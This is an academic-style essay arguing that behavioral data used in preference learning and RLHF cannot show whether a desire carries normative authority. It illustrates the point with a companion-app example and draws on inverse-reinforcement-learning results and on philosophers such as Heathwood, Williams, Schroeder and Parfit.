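# Why preference-learning data cannot show which desires carry normative authority

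## What preference learning observes and what it infers

Preference learning is a family of methods, shared by machine learning and economics, for inferring what people want from what they choose, do or rate. Navigation services use it to learn how drivers weigh traffic against distance, and AI companies use it to train chatbots on the judgments of paid raters. The result is an estimate of the direction and strength of a desire, where "desire" means only a state that moves a person toward some outcome. Engineers then usually build a system that acts on the estimate. One philosophical objection is that the data cannot justify this last step, even if the inference works perfectly, because two models can predict exactly the same behavior when only one of them includes the claim that the desire counts in favor of its own satisfaction.

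### From behavior to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the search for behavior that collects as much reward as possible over time, given a reward function that assigns a number to each thing that can happen. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual setup. It includes states (the situations a person can be in), actions, a transition rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The person's policy is the probability of each action in each state. The observer sees either the policy or a sample of it.

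Suppose a person spends each free evening either opening an AI companion app or phoning a friend. Over 100 evenings, the person opens the app on 80 and phones on 20. If we treat the evenings as alike for now, so that there is only one state, the estimated policy is 0.8 for the app and 0.2 for the call. The log contains no reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) describes the same gap in purchase histories, coupon redemptions and physicians' treatment decisions. These records hold states, actions and next states, and the analyst has to supply the rest.

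What the analyst supplies is a behavioral model, an assumption about how reward produces action. The simplest one is that people always take the best action available, but then an 80/20 split makes sense only if the app and the call are exactly tied. Most work therefore assumes noisy rationality (also called Boltzmann rationality):

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value of a)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards. The probability of choosing an action is the exponential of β times its value, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all available actions. The number β sets how closely choice follows value. All actions are equally likely when β = 0, and the probability of the best action approaches 1 as β grows. If one action is worth 1 unit more than the only alternative, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time and a person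 with β = 3 about 95%.

We can also use the formula in reverse to infer values from choice frequencies. The natural logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the difference in their values. The odds of choosing the companion app over the phone call are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so β times the difference in value between the app and the call is about 1.39.

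It does not specify what the noise is. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how two fields explain it. Economists usually assume that the person chooses perfectly well but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as, perhaps, news the friend had on those 20 evenings. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning more often assume a taste for varied behavior or treat the departures as errors. Kang proves that the economists' version and the taste-for-variety version give identical choice probabilities when suitably normalized, so observers cannot distinguish them from a log of choices.

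The behavioral model also has to be roughly right, and simple models often are not. People seem to discount the future in a different pattern than most algorithms assume, and Skalse and Abate find that even a mild mistake about the discount factor can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a serious practical problem, but a better psychology of choice would help with it.

### Reward models

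For a chatbot the difficulty is that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning one: a person gives feedback, a reward model learns to score outcomes in line with that feedback, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score well. The commonest feedback today is a comparison. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the pick to a pair of scores:

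P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

This is the noisy-rationality formula again, with two options and β fixed at 1, so the predicted probability depends only on the gap r(a) − r(b). *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models trained on comparisons. The training penalty on each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is 0.69 if the two answers score equally, about 0.05 if the chosen answer scores 3 points higher, and about 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Engineers typically start from a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a part that returns a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. The resulting model can score answers that no person has compared.

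Training then uses the reward model's scores in place of people's judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard method, which trains the chatbot to maximize its expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. When the penalty is weak, a small gap in score can move a lot of probability. In the companion-app example, suppose an assistant at first suggests the app and the phone call equally often, and its reward model has learned the gap of 1.39 in favor of the app. If score and penalty have equal weight, training moves the assistant to 4-to-1 odds, which is the person's own ratio. If the score has five times the weight of the penalty, the odds become 4 to the fifth power, or 1,024 to 1, so the assistant almost never suggests phoning a friend, even though the person does so on one evening in five.

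Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They still use people's choices to shape the system's behavior, so the argument applies to them too.

### What the data record

A demonstration records each action someone took in the situations that came up. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. A trip shows the roads a driver took but not which others the driver considered, and Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a model can match observed routes without recovering anyone's preferences. Some demonstrations are also performances. An expert pilot who flies a helicopter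 for a robotics team shows how to do the task well, which may have little to do with what the pilot would like to be doing.

Clicks and purchases record what a person opened, bought or continued using, given the options available at the time. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people reading serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. From those decisions and the text of the chapters, the researchers estimate how rewarding the next episode is. This kind of data comes closest to the companion-app log, because readers choose for themselves and spend their own time. Such data don't show why readers continued, or whether they were glad the next morning that they had.

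A pairwise choice records only that a person preferred one answer to another. The record is the same whether the person finds both answers excellent or both dreadful. A rating also records where an answer falls on a scale, or whether it meets some threshold. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two such thresholds can determine quantities that comparisons alone leave undetermined.

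Many of the comparisons and ratings behind chatbots come from paid raters, and here it is easy to misread what the data are about. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs a rater may be doing, and complains that developers rarely say which one they have in mind. A rater may be extending the designers' own judgment to new cases. The question is then something like "Which best fits company policy?", and the designers can check the answers against labels they wrote themselves and overrule any they dislike. Alternatively the rater supplies evidence, either about a fact or about what most people would find offensive. Or the rater sits on something like a small legislature, and the designers have reason to follow its verdict even when they disagree. (Coyne calls this last role "authority", meaning the standing of some people to bind others. Whether one of a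 person's own desires has any claim to satisfaction is a separate matter.)

In the first two jobs, raters are not reporting what they want for themselves. A rater whose guideline discourages dependence on companion apps may prefer answers that recommend phoning a friend, then use a companion app at home. The ratings and the app use are both accurate records, but a reward model trained on the ratings would estimate the guideline well and the rater's desires poorly. Only an open question, such as which answer the rater prefers, comes close to eliciting a personal preference, and even then the answers being compared were usually written for somebody else.

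### The ordinary ambiguities

Even clean data on a person's own choices leave the reward function partly undetermined. Adding 10 points to every score leaves each Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, because the formula contains only differences between scores. The scale is also undetermined unless someone fixes the amount of noise. For example, a β of 1 with a gap of 1.39 predicts the same choice probabilities as a β of 2 with a gap of about 0.69. Standard reward models set β to 1, which hides this ambiguity. When the model also estimates how far to trust each rater, the sign can be undetermined too. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows that reversing every reward and every rater's trustworthiness leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved related impossibility results in 2018 for learning a person's rewards and decision process together.

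Shaping is the least obvious of the ambiguities, and it arises when choices unfold over time. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Write γ for the discount factor, s for the current state and s′ for the next, and change the reward for each action by

Φ(s) − γ · (expected Φ(s′))

Kang, restating earlier results by Magnac and Thesmar and by Cao and colleagues, shows that for noisily rational choosers, with the transition rule and the discount factor held fixed, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a term of this form. Let Φ be 5 for an evening that begins in loneliness and 0 for any other. The altered reward function adds 5 points to every action on a lonely evening and subtracts 5 points, discounted by one day, from any action that makes the next evening lonely. Over any run of evenings the additions and subtractions cancel, except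 for the value of Φ on the first evening, which the person cannot change. If the app tends to make tomorrow lonelier, the altered function assigns much less reward to opening it tonight and much more to being lonely tomorrow, but the person still opens it on the same 80 evenings.

Rawat and Rust point out that rewards which fit behavior equally well in one environment can predict different behavior in another, so a self-driving car with the wrong reward may manage in the city and fail in the country. But Cao and colleagues showed that observing the same agent in two environments determines the reward up to a constant, if the environments' transition rules differ enough. Analysts can also assume that one payoff is known, as Lee, Sudhir and Wang did when they set the reward for leaving the story to zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is "far from innocuous" because, if it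 is wrong, the model can fit the behavior perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

All these ambiguities are about which desire the person has. We may not know whether the person wants the app itself or the state it leaves them in, or whether the desire is strong but followed erratically or weak but followed closely. These are factual questions, and better data or well-founded assumptions can narrow the possible answers, sometimes to one.

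### From wanting to serving

Suppose an observer has an accurate behavioral model, has seen the person in many settings, and has established how much more they want the app than the call. A designer still has to decide whether the assistant should offer the app at eight o'clock.

Economists often take this further step as part of the method. Rawat and Rust count the ability to work out a policy's effect on welfare as an advantage of recovering preferences. In their example, Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want under high taxes on new cars, and concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on gasoline would make most citizens better off. This may be quite reasonable for cars, but it treats the satisfaction of the estimated preferences as the measure of how well off people are, a premise that did not come from the car ownership data. In the fiction study,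 an accurate account of what readers want instead guides how the platform charges them. Lee, Sudhir and Wang found that a platform could earn more by placing its paywalls at the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

Leike and colleagues explicitly excluded from their scope the questions of whose preferences a system should follow, how to trade off the preferences of different users, and when an agent should disobey. The companion-app case involves one user and one well-measured desire, so only the question about disobedience applies to it. In the formulas, r measures how strongly the person leans toward an outcome, and β measures how reliably they act on that leaning. Neither represents whether the leaning is a reason to give the person that outcome, so a designer who concludes that the assistant should serve what the person wants needs a justification from outside the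 formulas.

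## What it means for a desire to have authority

The gap of 1.39 between the companion app and the phone call measures strength of desire. Authority is a separate property. The desire for the app has authority if it counts at all in favor of the person getting the app. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) illustrates the difference with a case from Fred Feldman. Lois is taking some children round a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one of the dinosaurs. She agrees, and so she now wants no dinosaur to eat her. Judged by what she would choose or pay for, this is one of the strongest desires she forms all day, and it is certain to be satisfied. Yet her day goes no better than it would have if she had never heard the remark.

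People who think desires have authority usually then give stronger desires more weight. Heathwood writes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that most or all of those who equate a good life with getting what one wants would agree that satisfying a stronger desire does a person more good. This rule presupposes that a desire counts and determines how much.

### Reasons, benefits and claims on others

Authority can mean at least three things. A desire may give the person who has it a reason to act on it. Satisfying it may make that person better off. Or the desire may oblige other people, including whoever designs the assistant, to help satisfy it or at least not to interfere.

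A desire can give someone a reason to act even when satisfying it does them no good. For example, a person has looked forward all day to an evening with a companion app, but at eight o'clock a friend in a very low mood messages them. They phone the friend, dreading the conversation, and the hour is as hard as they expected. (The example adapts one of Justin Gosling's, quoted by Heathwood, in which a man longs for a walk but goes to sit with a depressed acquaintance instead.) Nobody forced the call, so in some sense the person wanted to make it, and wanting to do right by the friend gave them a reason. But satisfying that desire did them no good, and the evening would have gone better for them with the app, even if they had most reason to give it up.

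Neither fact determines what anyone else owes the person. If the designers had programmed the assistant to block the call because it would spoil the evening, they would have wronged the person, even though their prediction was right. If on another night the person wanted the app only out of habit, with no reason for wanting it and no enjoyment to come, many people would still say that a company may not lock an adult out. They would be less willing to say that the company must keep supplying the app because somebody wants it very much.

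What others owe to a desire also depends on what they can do about it, so identical preferences might call for different responses. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, suggest that there may be nothing wrong with aligning a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user. They add that a system that could shape the whole future of humanity should not follow one person's whims.

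Most of the philosophical arguments concern reasons and well-being, so a designer who uses one to justify serving a desire also needs a premise about what designers owe to users.

### Reasons that begin with desire

Philosophers call a theory of reasons Humean, after David Hume, if it traces a person's reasons for action to that person's desires. Schroeder's *The Humean Theory of Reasons* starts with the example of a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand being around it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. The party is the same for both men, so the obvious explanation for the difference is that they want different things.

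Schroeder claims that all reasons for action work as Ronnie's does. In *Slaves of the Passions*, his book-length defense of this claim, he defines a fact R as a reason for a person to do A when the person has a desire for some outcome p, and R is part of what explains why doing A promotes p. Doing A promotes p if it makes p more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose the person wants a conversation before bed. The fact that the app answers at any hour is then a reason to open it, because this fact helps explain why opening the app makes a conversation more likely. The desire is the background condition that makes this fact a reason, rather than the reason itself.

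The standard objection is that this yields far too many reasons, since any passing whim would generate some. Schroeder replies that a reason can have almost no weight, and he denies that the strength of a desire determines the weight of the reason. His reply therefore depends heavily on his account of weight, which *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2014) argues is in danger of being vacuous. Even a committed Humean, then, may refuse to infer the importance of a desire from a number like 1.39.

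*Internal and external reasons* (Williams, 1981) defends a more cautious connection. A person's "motivational set" contains everything that can move them, including ordinary desires, loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation. A person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from that set. In Williams's test case, taken from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, but his family would say that he still has a reason to enlist.

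Williams argues against external reasons, which are supposed to hold whatever a person cares about. Owen's family, for example, claims that family honor gives him a reason to enlist even if he doesn't care about it. Williams holds that someone must be able to act for a reason, so a reason must be able to help explain what they did. The truth of the family's claim could not by itself explain anything Owen does, because the claim is supposed to hold whether or not he cares about family honor. Only his coming to believe it could. The family also needs him to reach that belief by reasoning correctly, since being swayed by a rousing speech would not show that the claim was true. But deliberation has to start from a motive he already has. If good reasoning from one of his motives could lead him to enlist, he already had a reason of the ordinary kind. If not, Williams concludes, the family's claim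 is false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying that things would be better if he enlisted.

The argument depends on whether reason alone can give a person a motive that their existing motives do not lead to. Williams admits that imagination can create and destroy desires, and that no fixed line separates reasoning from conversion. A critic can fairly ask how anyone could then show that Owen cannot reason from his existing motives to a desire to join the army. Williams thinks this vagueness is a bigger problem for his opponents, because they are the ones accusing Owen of irrationality.

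This only partly supports the desire-honoring model. Williams argues that there are no reasons without motives, but some motives may still give no reason. In his own example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, when it holds petrol. His desire to drink what is in the bottle gives him no reason to drink it, because it depends on a false belief. By the same test, someone who opens the companion app only because they think a human being is typing the replies has no reason to open it. Someone who knows that it is software, but whose desire for it is imprudent, passes the test; Williams says that imprudent and deviant desires raise different issues. But he also says that a person's motivational set changes as they think, and a log of past evenings records only what moved the person at the time.

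### Getting what one wants as a benefit

According to the simplest form of the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires come true. The best argument for the theory starts from the idea that what is good for someone has to engage that person somehow. Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, called any other picture of a person's good "intolerably alienated". It would be odd to congratulate someone on an excellent evening if nothing in it appealed to them, and desire theorists can explain why.

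Heathwood defends the theory by limiting it to desires of genuine attraction. To want something in this sense is to find it appealing and look forward to it with some enthusiasm. He argues that only these desires bear on well-being. He contrasts them with desires in what he calls the behavioral sense, which are just states that dispose a person to try to get something. In this sense, people most want to do whatever they voluntarily do, and their hypothetical choices fix how much they want it. Psychologists study a related split, in which someone wants something without liking it.

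Heathwood illustrates the restriction with a smoker who resolves to quit and gets through a month of almost constant craving. Throughout the month, his strongest behavioral desire is not to smoke, and that desire is satisfied. If behavioral desires counted, the month would have been very good for him, yet he says he would never want to repeat it. Heathwood's explanation is that it was the cigarettes that attracted him, so the month was full of frustration, even if it helped his later health.

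A reward function estimates the strength of desires as revealed by choice, which is also how Heathwood defines the strength of a merely behavioral desire. This is a problem for preference learning because Heathwood, a leading defender of desire theories of welfare, holds that some of what choices reveal has no bearing on how well a life goes. The log counts the evening of the dutiful phone call as one of the 20 on which the person chose to call. For Heathwood, that call contributed little or nothing to the person's good, except so far as something about helping the friend really appealed to them. He knows that economists like the behavioral sense of desire because they can measure it, but answers that ease of measurement is no sign that a theory of welfare is true.

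Critics respond that many attractions are bad for us. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, lists the kinds of desire they usually cite, including ill-informed, irrational, base, pointless and artificially aroused desires. He argues that each kind either is not really defective or is defective in a way that his theory allows for. One way to allow for a defect is to consider the person's other desires. If an app keeps someone up until three, the evening satisfies one desire but may frustrate a dozen the next day. A desire theorist can say that the evening was bad for them on balance while still counting the satisfaction as a small good.

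### Whether wanting counts at all

In 1993, Warren Quinn published a thought experiment that challenges the view that desires are a source of reasons. He imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not to hear music or news. Quinn could not see how this state gave him any reason to turn on a radio. May points out that nothing in the man's mind shows what he finds favorable about the act, whereas the act makes sense if we add that he dislikes silence. Quinn concludes that merely being disposed to do something does not count in favor of doing it.

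Desire's defenders have several answers, and they do not all defend the same thing. Heathwood agrees about the radio man and says that his well-being is not at stake because his desire is merely behavioral. Others could say that he has no desire at all. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, report that most philosophers since Hume have taken desires to be states that motivate, but that on an older view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, to desire something is to see it as good in some way. The radio man sees nothing good about radios being on, so on the older view he does not desire it. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, argues that satisfying even a desire to count blades of grass contributes to a person's well-being, provided that the person can describe the activity so that others see what attracts them to it. With this condition Bruckner grants much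 of what Quinn wanted, since it excludes urges that people cannot make intelligible to anyone else.

T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit argue more generally that our reasons come from the things we want and what is good about them, and that our wanting them adds nothing. Copp and Sobel (2002) quote Scanlon as saying that he once thought the idea of desire was clearer than that of a reason, but later decided that this "got things almost exactly backward". The app may be worth opening because it is soothing, funny or good practice in Portuguese, and on this view the person's desire to open it is at best a response to such facts.

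Humeans can point to Ronnie and Bradley again, since the same party gives the two men different reasons. Scanlon's side will answer that Ronnie would enjoy the dancing and Bradley would hate it, and that enjoyment is part of what makes an evening good. The Humean then asks why enjoyment matters, if not because people want it. Heathwood suspects that pleasure is itself a matter of desire, so that to take pleasure in something is to be attracted to it while believing that it is happening. The underlying dispute is over whether enjoyment or attraction explains the importance of the other, and neither side has a decisive argument.

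The Humean view also has difficulties. Parfit asked about a person who, having thought clearly about it, has no present desire to avoid a period of future agony. Surely that person has a reason to avoid it. Williams discusses someone who has no interest in getting what they need, even after deliberating without false beliefs, and accepts that in his sense this person has no reason to get it. He adds that we seldom know that anyone fits this description, and that when we tell a patient who claims not to care about his health that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he does care.

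Quinn, Scanlon and Parfit deny authority wholesale. They think that no desire gives a reason merely by being a desire, so the desire for the app has no special defect. This matters for what a designer should do. A wholesale denier who finds the app amusing and harmless may recommend it on the same 80 evenings as a Humean would. Advice is much more likely to conflict when someone denies authority selectively, granting it to most desires and withholding it from this one because of where it came from or what it leads to. (Harry Frankfurt, Gary Watson and Christine Korsgaard, in different ways, look to whether the person endorses the desire.)

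### Suspicion of particular desires

An earlier case of Parfit's, from 1984, closely resembles the companion app. He proposes to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will supply all the drug you need. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, though it would become very painful if it went unsatisfied for an hour, and the injection gives no pleasure. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, Parfit has greatly improved your life, a conclusion he considers absurd. By the same reasoning, a company that creates a craving for its app and satisfies it every evening could claim to have improved its users' lives.

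For Heathwood, whether satisfying the addict's desire benefits him depends on how he experiences it each morning. If he feels only compulsion, the desire is merely behavioral and satisfying it does not benefit him. If the drug really appeals to him, and it causes no illness, rising dose or damage to the rest of his life, Heathwood accepts that he benefits, even if he wishes he didn't have the addiction. He observes that we do people a kindness when we introduce them to a food or a hobby they come to love. This position is consistent, but it will not reassure someone who thinks that manufacturing a desire taints it.

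Buddhists have a much older reason for distrusting some desires. In the Pali Canon, the scriptures of early Buddhism, the second of the Four Noble Truths is that craving (*tanha*) is the basis of suffering. Webster, in *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon*, warns against the common idea that Buddhists therefore want to end all desire. The texts use many terms for wanting, and he finds that Buddhism does not condemn every kind of desire they describe. Ending all desire also seems paradoxical, since someone who sets out to stop desiring seems to have acquired one more desire. Wayne Alt answered that this last desire disappears once the person succeeds, but John Visvader objected that eliminating desires one by one leaves the desiring mind untouched. Webster thinks this exchange relied on too simple a notion of desire, and he reads the texts as teaching selective denial.

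Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, applies the idea to digital platforms. He describes "algorithmically reinforced craving" and reward structures that foster addictive engagement and make desires turn over faster. He thinks it is not enough for AI systems to deliver what users want. He also thinks people who lose control of their attention can no longer tell choice from compulsion. If he is right about the companion app, satisfying the user each evening helps produce the craving they feel the next.

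A defender of desire such as Heathwood can accept most of this. If the app leaves its user restless and less able to enjoy other things, it frustrates many of the user's desires, and Heathwood can agree that it is bad for the user. He and the Buddhist disagree only about cravings that are attractive, easily satisfied and free of bad effects, and the Buddhist may doubt that any such cravings exist.

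René Girard, a theorist of literature and culture, held that people learn what to want by imitating one another. Taylor explains in an essay on Girard's theory that imitation makes two people want the same object, and the resulting rivalry can grow into violence and scapegoating. If desires are learned this way, we might suspect that a desire someone picked up from other people is not really theirs. For example, a person may have downloaded an app only because everyone at work was talking about it.

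Rebecca Adams, a scholar of Girard's work, thought that this suspicion could itself do harm. As a woman whose legitimate desires others had suppressed, she did not want a theory whose remedy was to renounce more of them. She replied with an example from an episode of *Star Trek*. Kamala, a being engineered to mirror whatever her partner desires, spends time with Captain Picard, who desires only that she be free. By copying his desire, she comes to want to live her own life. If a desire can be both borrowed and one's own, imitation cannot by itself deprive it of authority. Taylor finds the idea promising but notes that Adams rests it on a single, highly idealized example. A simpler objection to the suspicion is that, if imitation is as pervasive as Girard believed, it gives us no more reason to distrust the desire for the companion app than the desire to phone a friend.

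Dale and Saad explain evolutionary debunking arguments with an example about a pill. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true by coincidence, but you are no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. A debunker claims that natural selection shaped our values without tracking the truth about what is valuable, and concludes that our values are unjustified. Global versions of the argument cover all our values, or all of morality, while local versions target particular values, such as the priority we give to ourselves. A local debunker might say that we prize a warm, attentive voice because such voices once helped our ancestors survive, and that an app now triggers the same response.

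Dale and Saad call the status of these debunking arguments extremely controversial and describe two replies. The first is that when an argument would undermine a great many of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than the beliefs. The second is that there are no truths about value independent of our attitudes. For example, nobody worries that etiquette evolved without tracking the facts of etiquette, because our attitudes determine what those facts are. Sharon Street, who devised one of the best-known debunking arguments, gives the second reply.

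A mere craving is not a belief and contains no claim that could be unjustified, so the argument applies to a desire only if desiring something includes judging it good, as the older tradition holds. Otherwise, it applies to the designer's opinion that the desire deserves to be served. Even then, it can only remove support for that opinion. A desire's evolutionary history does not show that the desire lacks authority, just as the pill does not show that the baobab belief is false. Natural selection presumably had as much influence on the opposite opinion, that we ought to resist such cravings.

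### Which denials evidence can test

Only some of these denials depend on a claim about causes or psychology. The table separates the factual claim from the normative premise needed to reach the conclusion.

| Ground for denial | Scope | Factual claim | Further premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio man | Wholesale | None about actual people | A disposition to act gives no reason to act |
| Reasons come from the object | Wholesale | None | Only what is good about the thing wanted counts in its favor |
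| No genuine attraction (Heathwood) | Selective | The person does not find the thing appealing | Only attraction makes satisfaction a benefit |
| Craving | Selective | Craving produces dissatisfaction | A desire that does this does not count in its own favor |
| Imitation | Selective at first, nearly wholesale if everyone imitates | The person copied the desire from others | A copied desire has less authority |
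| Evolutionary origin | Either | Natural selection shaped the evaluation | Selection does not track what is valuable |

Evidence can test the factual claims directly. Suppose a Buddhist critic predicts that evenings on the app will leave the person more restless and less satisfied, but careful observation over a year finds them calmer and no more attached to the app than before. The critic then needs a different reason to keep denying the desire's authority. But the prediction must be one that observation could disprove. If the critic applies the word "craving" only to desires that have already led to dissatisfaction, the claim that craving leads to dissatisfaction is true by definition.

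Even if the prediction comes true, the critic still needs the premise in the last column. Heathwood could accept every finding about restlessness and agree with the critic that the person should delete the app. He could still disagree about the desire's authority, believing that each satisfied evening was worth something in itself.

Someone who shares Scanlon's view and someone who shares Schroeder's can expect a person to behave the same way over the 80 evenings, have the same moods the next morning, and give the same answers to any questionnaire. They disagree only about whether the person's wanting the app ever counted in favor of opening it, which Scanlon denies.

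## Why opposed models can fit the same choices

A follower of Scanlon and a follower of Schroeder can describe the companion-app user in the same way, with a β of 1 and a difference in value of ln 4, or about 1.39, in favor of the app. The desire-honoring model also includes the claim that the desire for the app counts in favor of satisfying it, while the desire-denying model includes the claim that it does not. The argument that no record of choices can decide between the two models follows.

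1. The data used in preference learning are records of behavior: choices, demonstrations, comparisons and ratings.
2. The two models give every such record the same probability.
3. Evidence changes the relative credibility of two models only if they give that evidence different probabilities.
4. So the data leave the relative credibility of the two models unchanged (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. The two models imply opposite answers to whether an assistant should help the person satisfy the desire.
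6. So the data cannot tell a designer whether the assistant should help (from 4 and 5).

Premise 1 is close to a definition. A longer log, a log from another city and a rater's score are all records of what someone did. The argument does not yet cover other kinds of evidence, such as what people say on reflection about their own desires or how they feel the morning after a choice.

Premise 2 holds because of how we built the models. The noisy-rationality formula depends only on β and the values of the two actions, which are the same in both models, so each predicts a 0.8 probability of choosing the app every evening. Even if we started with the most accurate account of a person that anyone ever produces, adding the claim that the desire has authority would give the same predictions as adding the claim that it doesn't.

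Premise 3 follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence. The odds between two models after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities the two models gave that evidence. Both models give the exact sequence of 80 app evenings and 20 phone evenings a probability of 0.8⁸⁰ × 0.2²⁰, or about 1.9 × 10⁻²², so the odds between them do not change. The same log raises the odds of either model by a factor of about 13 against a rival that predicts the app with probability 0.7.

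Real designers' opinions may be less tidy than these two models. Suppose a designer believes that desires with authority leave people free to do something else now and then, whereas cravings rarely do. The 20 evenings on the phone will then raise her credence in the honoring model, but only because of this prior belief, which the log provides no evidence for. Another designer may think that people stick most faithfully to what they truly value, and so count the same 20 evenings against the app.

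### One evening's decision

At eight o'clock the assistant either offers to open the app or does not. Suppose everyone agrees that a person who spends the evening on the app loses some sleep and a conversation with a friend, and that this loss is 3 on some scale of how much things matter. If the desire has authority, satisfying it is worth 4, so helping comes to +1 overall. If the desire has no authority, nothing offsets the loss, so helping comes to −3. Not helping is worth 0 in both cases.

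Let c be a designer's credence in the honoring model, meaning how probable she thinks it is. The expected value of helping is

c · 1 + (1 − c) · (−3) = 4c − 3

which is positive only when c is above 0.75. A designer who starts at 80% gets +0.2 and has the assistant offer the app. A colleague who starts at 70% gets −0.2 and has it stay silent. Now let them watch the person for another 100 evenings, or another 10,000. They will agree ever more closely about how often the person opens the app, but one will still be at 80% and the other at 70%. People with different opinions often converge when they share enough evidence, but only if the possibilities they disagree about lead to different predictions.

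We chose the numbers so that these two designers would give different advice. The designer at 80% puts the expected worth of satisfying the desire at 3.2, and her colleague puts it at 2.8, so their advice differs only if the loss from the evening lies between those figures. If the loss were only 1, both would offer the app despite their disagreement.

Premise 5 also depends on whether an evening on the app has a downside. Someone who thinks it has none, and that the desire gives no reason to satisfy it, has no objection to offering the app. The advice is opposite only if there is a downside that the satisfaction would have to outweigh, or if the person makes the stronger claim that the desire is a reason against satisfying it.

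None of these payoffs comes from the log, and a designer cannot convert the 1.39 into a worth of 4 without assuming that the desire has some authority.

### Wants that fit any behavior

The honoring and denying models agree about what the person wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone does not determine what a person wants. They describe a person using a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behavior and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The pair fits a person if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly what the person does. To set aside the problem of small samples, they assume the observer knows the person's whole policy. The observer can then predict every action and would learn nothing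 by watching longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. For example, someone who longs to phone a friend every evening, but opens an app on 80 evenings out of 100 from a habit that no desire affects, leaves the same log as someone who opens it equally often because they like it.

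Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a less artificial match. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p with the reward function −R produces the same behavior as p with R, because the two minus signs cancel. In the companion-app example, a β of 1 with a difference of 1.39 in favor of the app predicts the same odds as a β of −1 with a difference of 1.39 in favor of the call. In the second case, the person wants the call but tends to choose the app.

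| What the person wants | How they act on it | Chance of the app | What would serve the want |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app, by 1.39 | Noisily rational, β = 1 | 0.8 | Offering the app |
| The call, by 1.39 | Noisily anti-rational, β = −1 | 0.8 | Suggesting the call |
| Neither | By a habit that no desire affects | 0.8 | Nothing in particular |
| The call, very much | By the same habit | 0.8 | Suggesting the call |

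Skalse and Abate work out how much remains uncertain about the reward function under each of the standard behavioral models used in inverse reinforcement learning. The uncertainty is greater when the behavioral model is also unknown, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's work. Watching the person in more environments does not generally help, because a behavioral model can specify any response to any environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, its performance is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behavior.

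A natural reply is that nobody is like the people in the lower rows. A reader makes this kind of objection in the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, which restates the result for a wider audience. That morning the reader had picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves in the gut. Surely, the reader argues, we can discard any reward function that ranks the stabbing higher. Armstrong agrees that any particular reward function is easy to exclude, but he thinks so many others remain that anyone who added enough rules to exclude them all would have written the right one by hand. The reader is not convinced, and suspects that a few sensible tests on a large set of examples might be enough.

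The reader may be right about that, but the tests still have to be based on something other than the behavior. We reject the stabbing preference because we assume that people mostly avoid what they dread.

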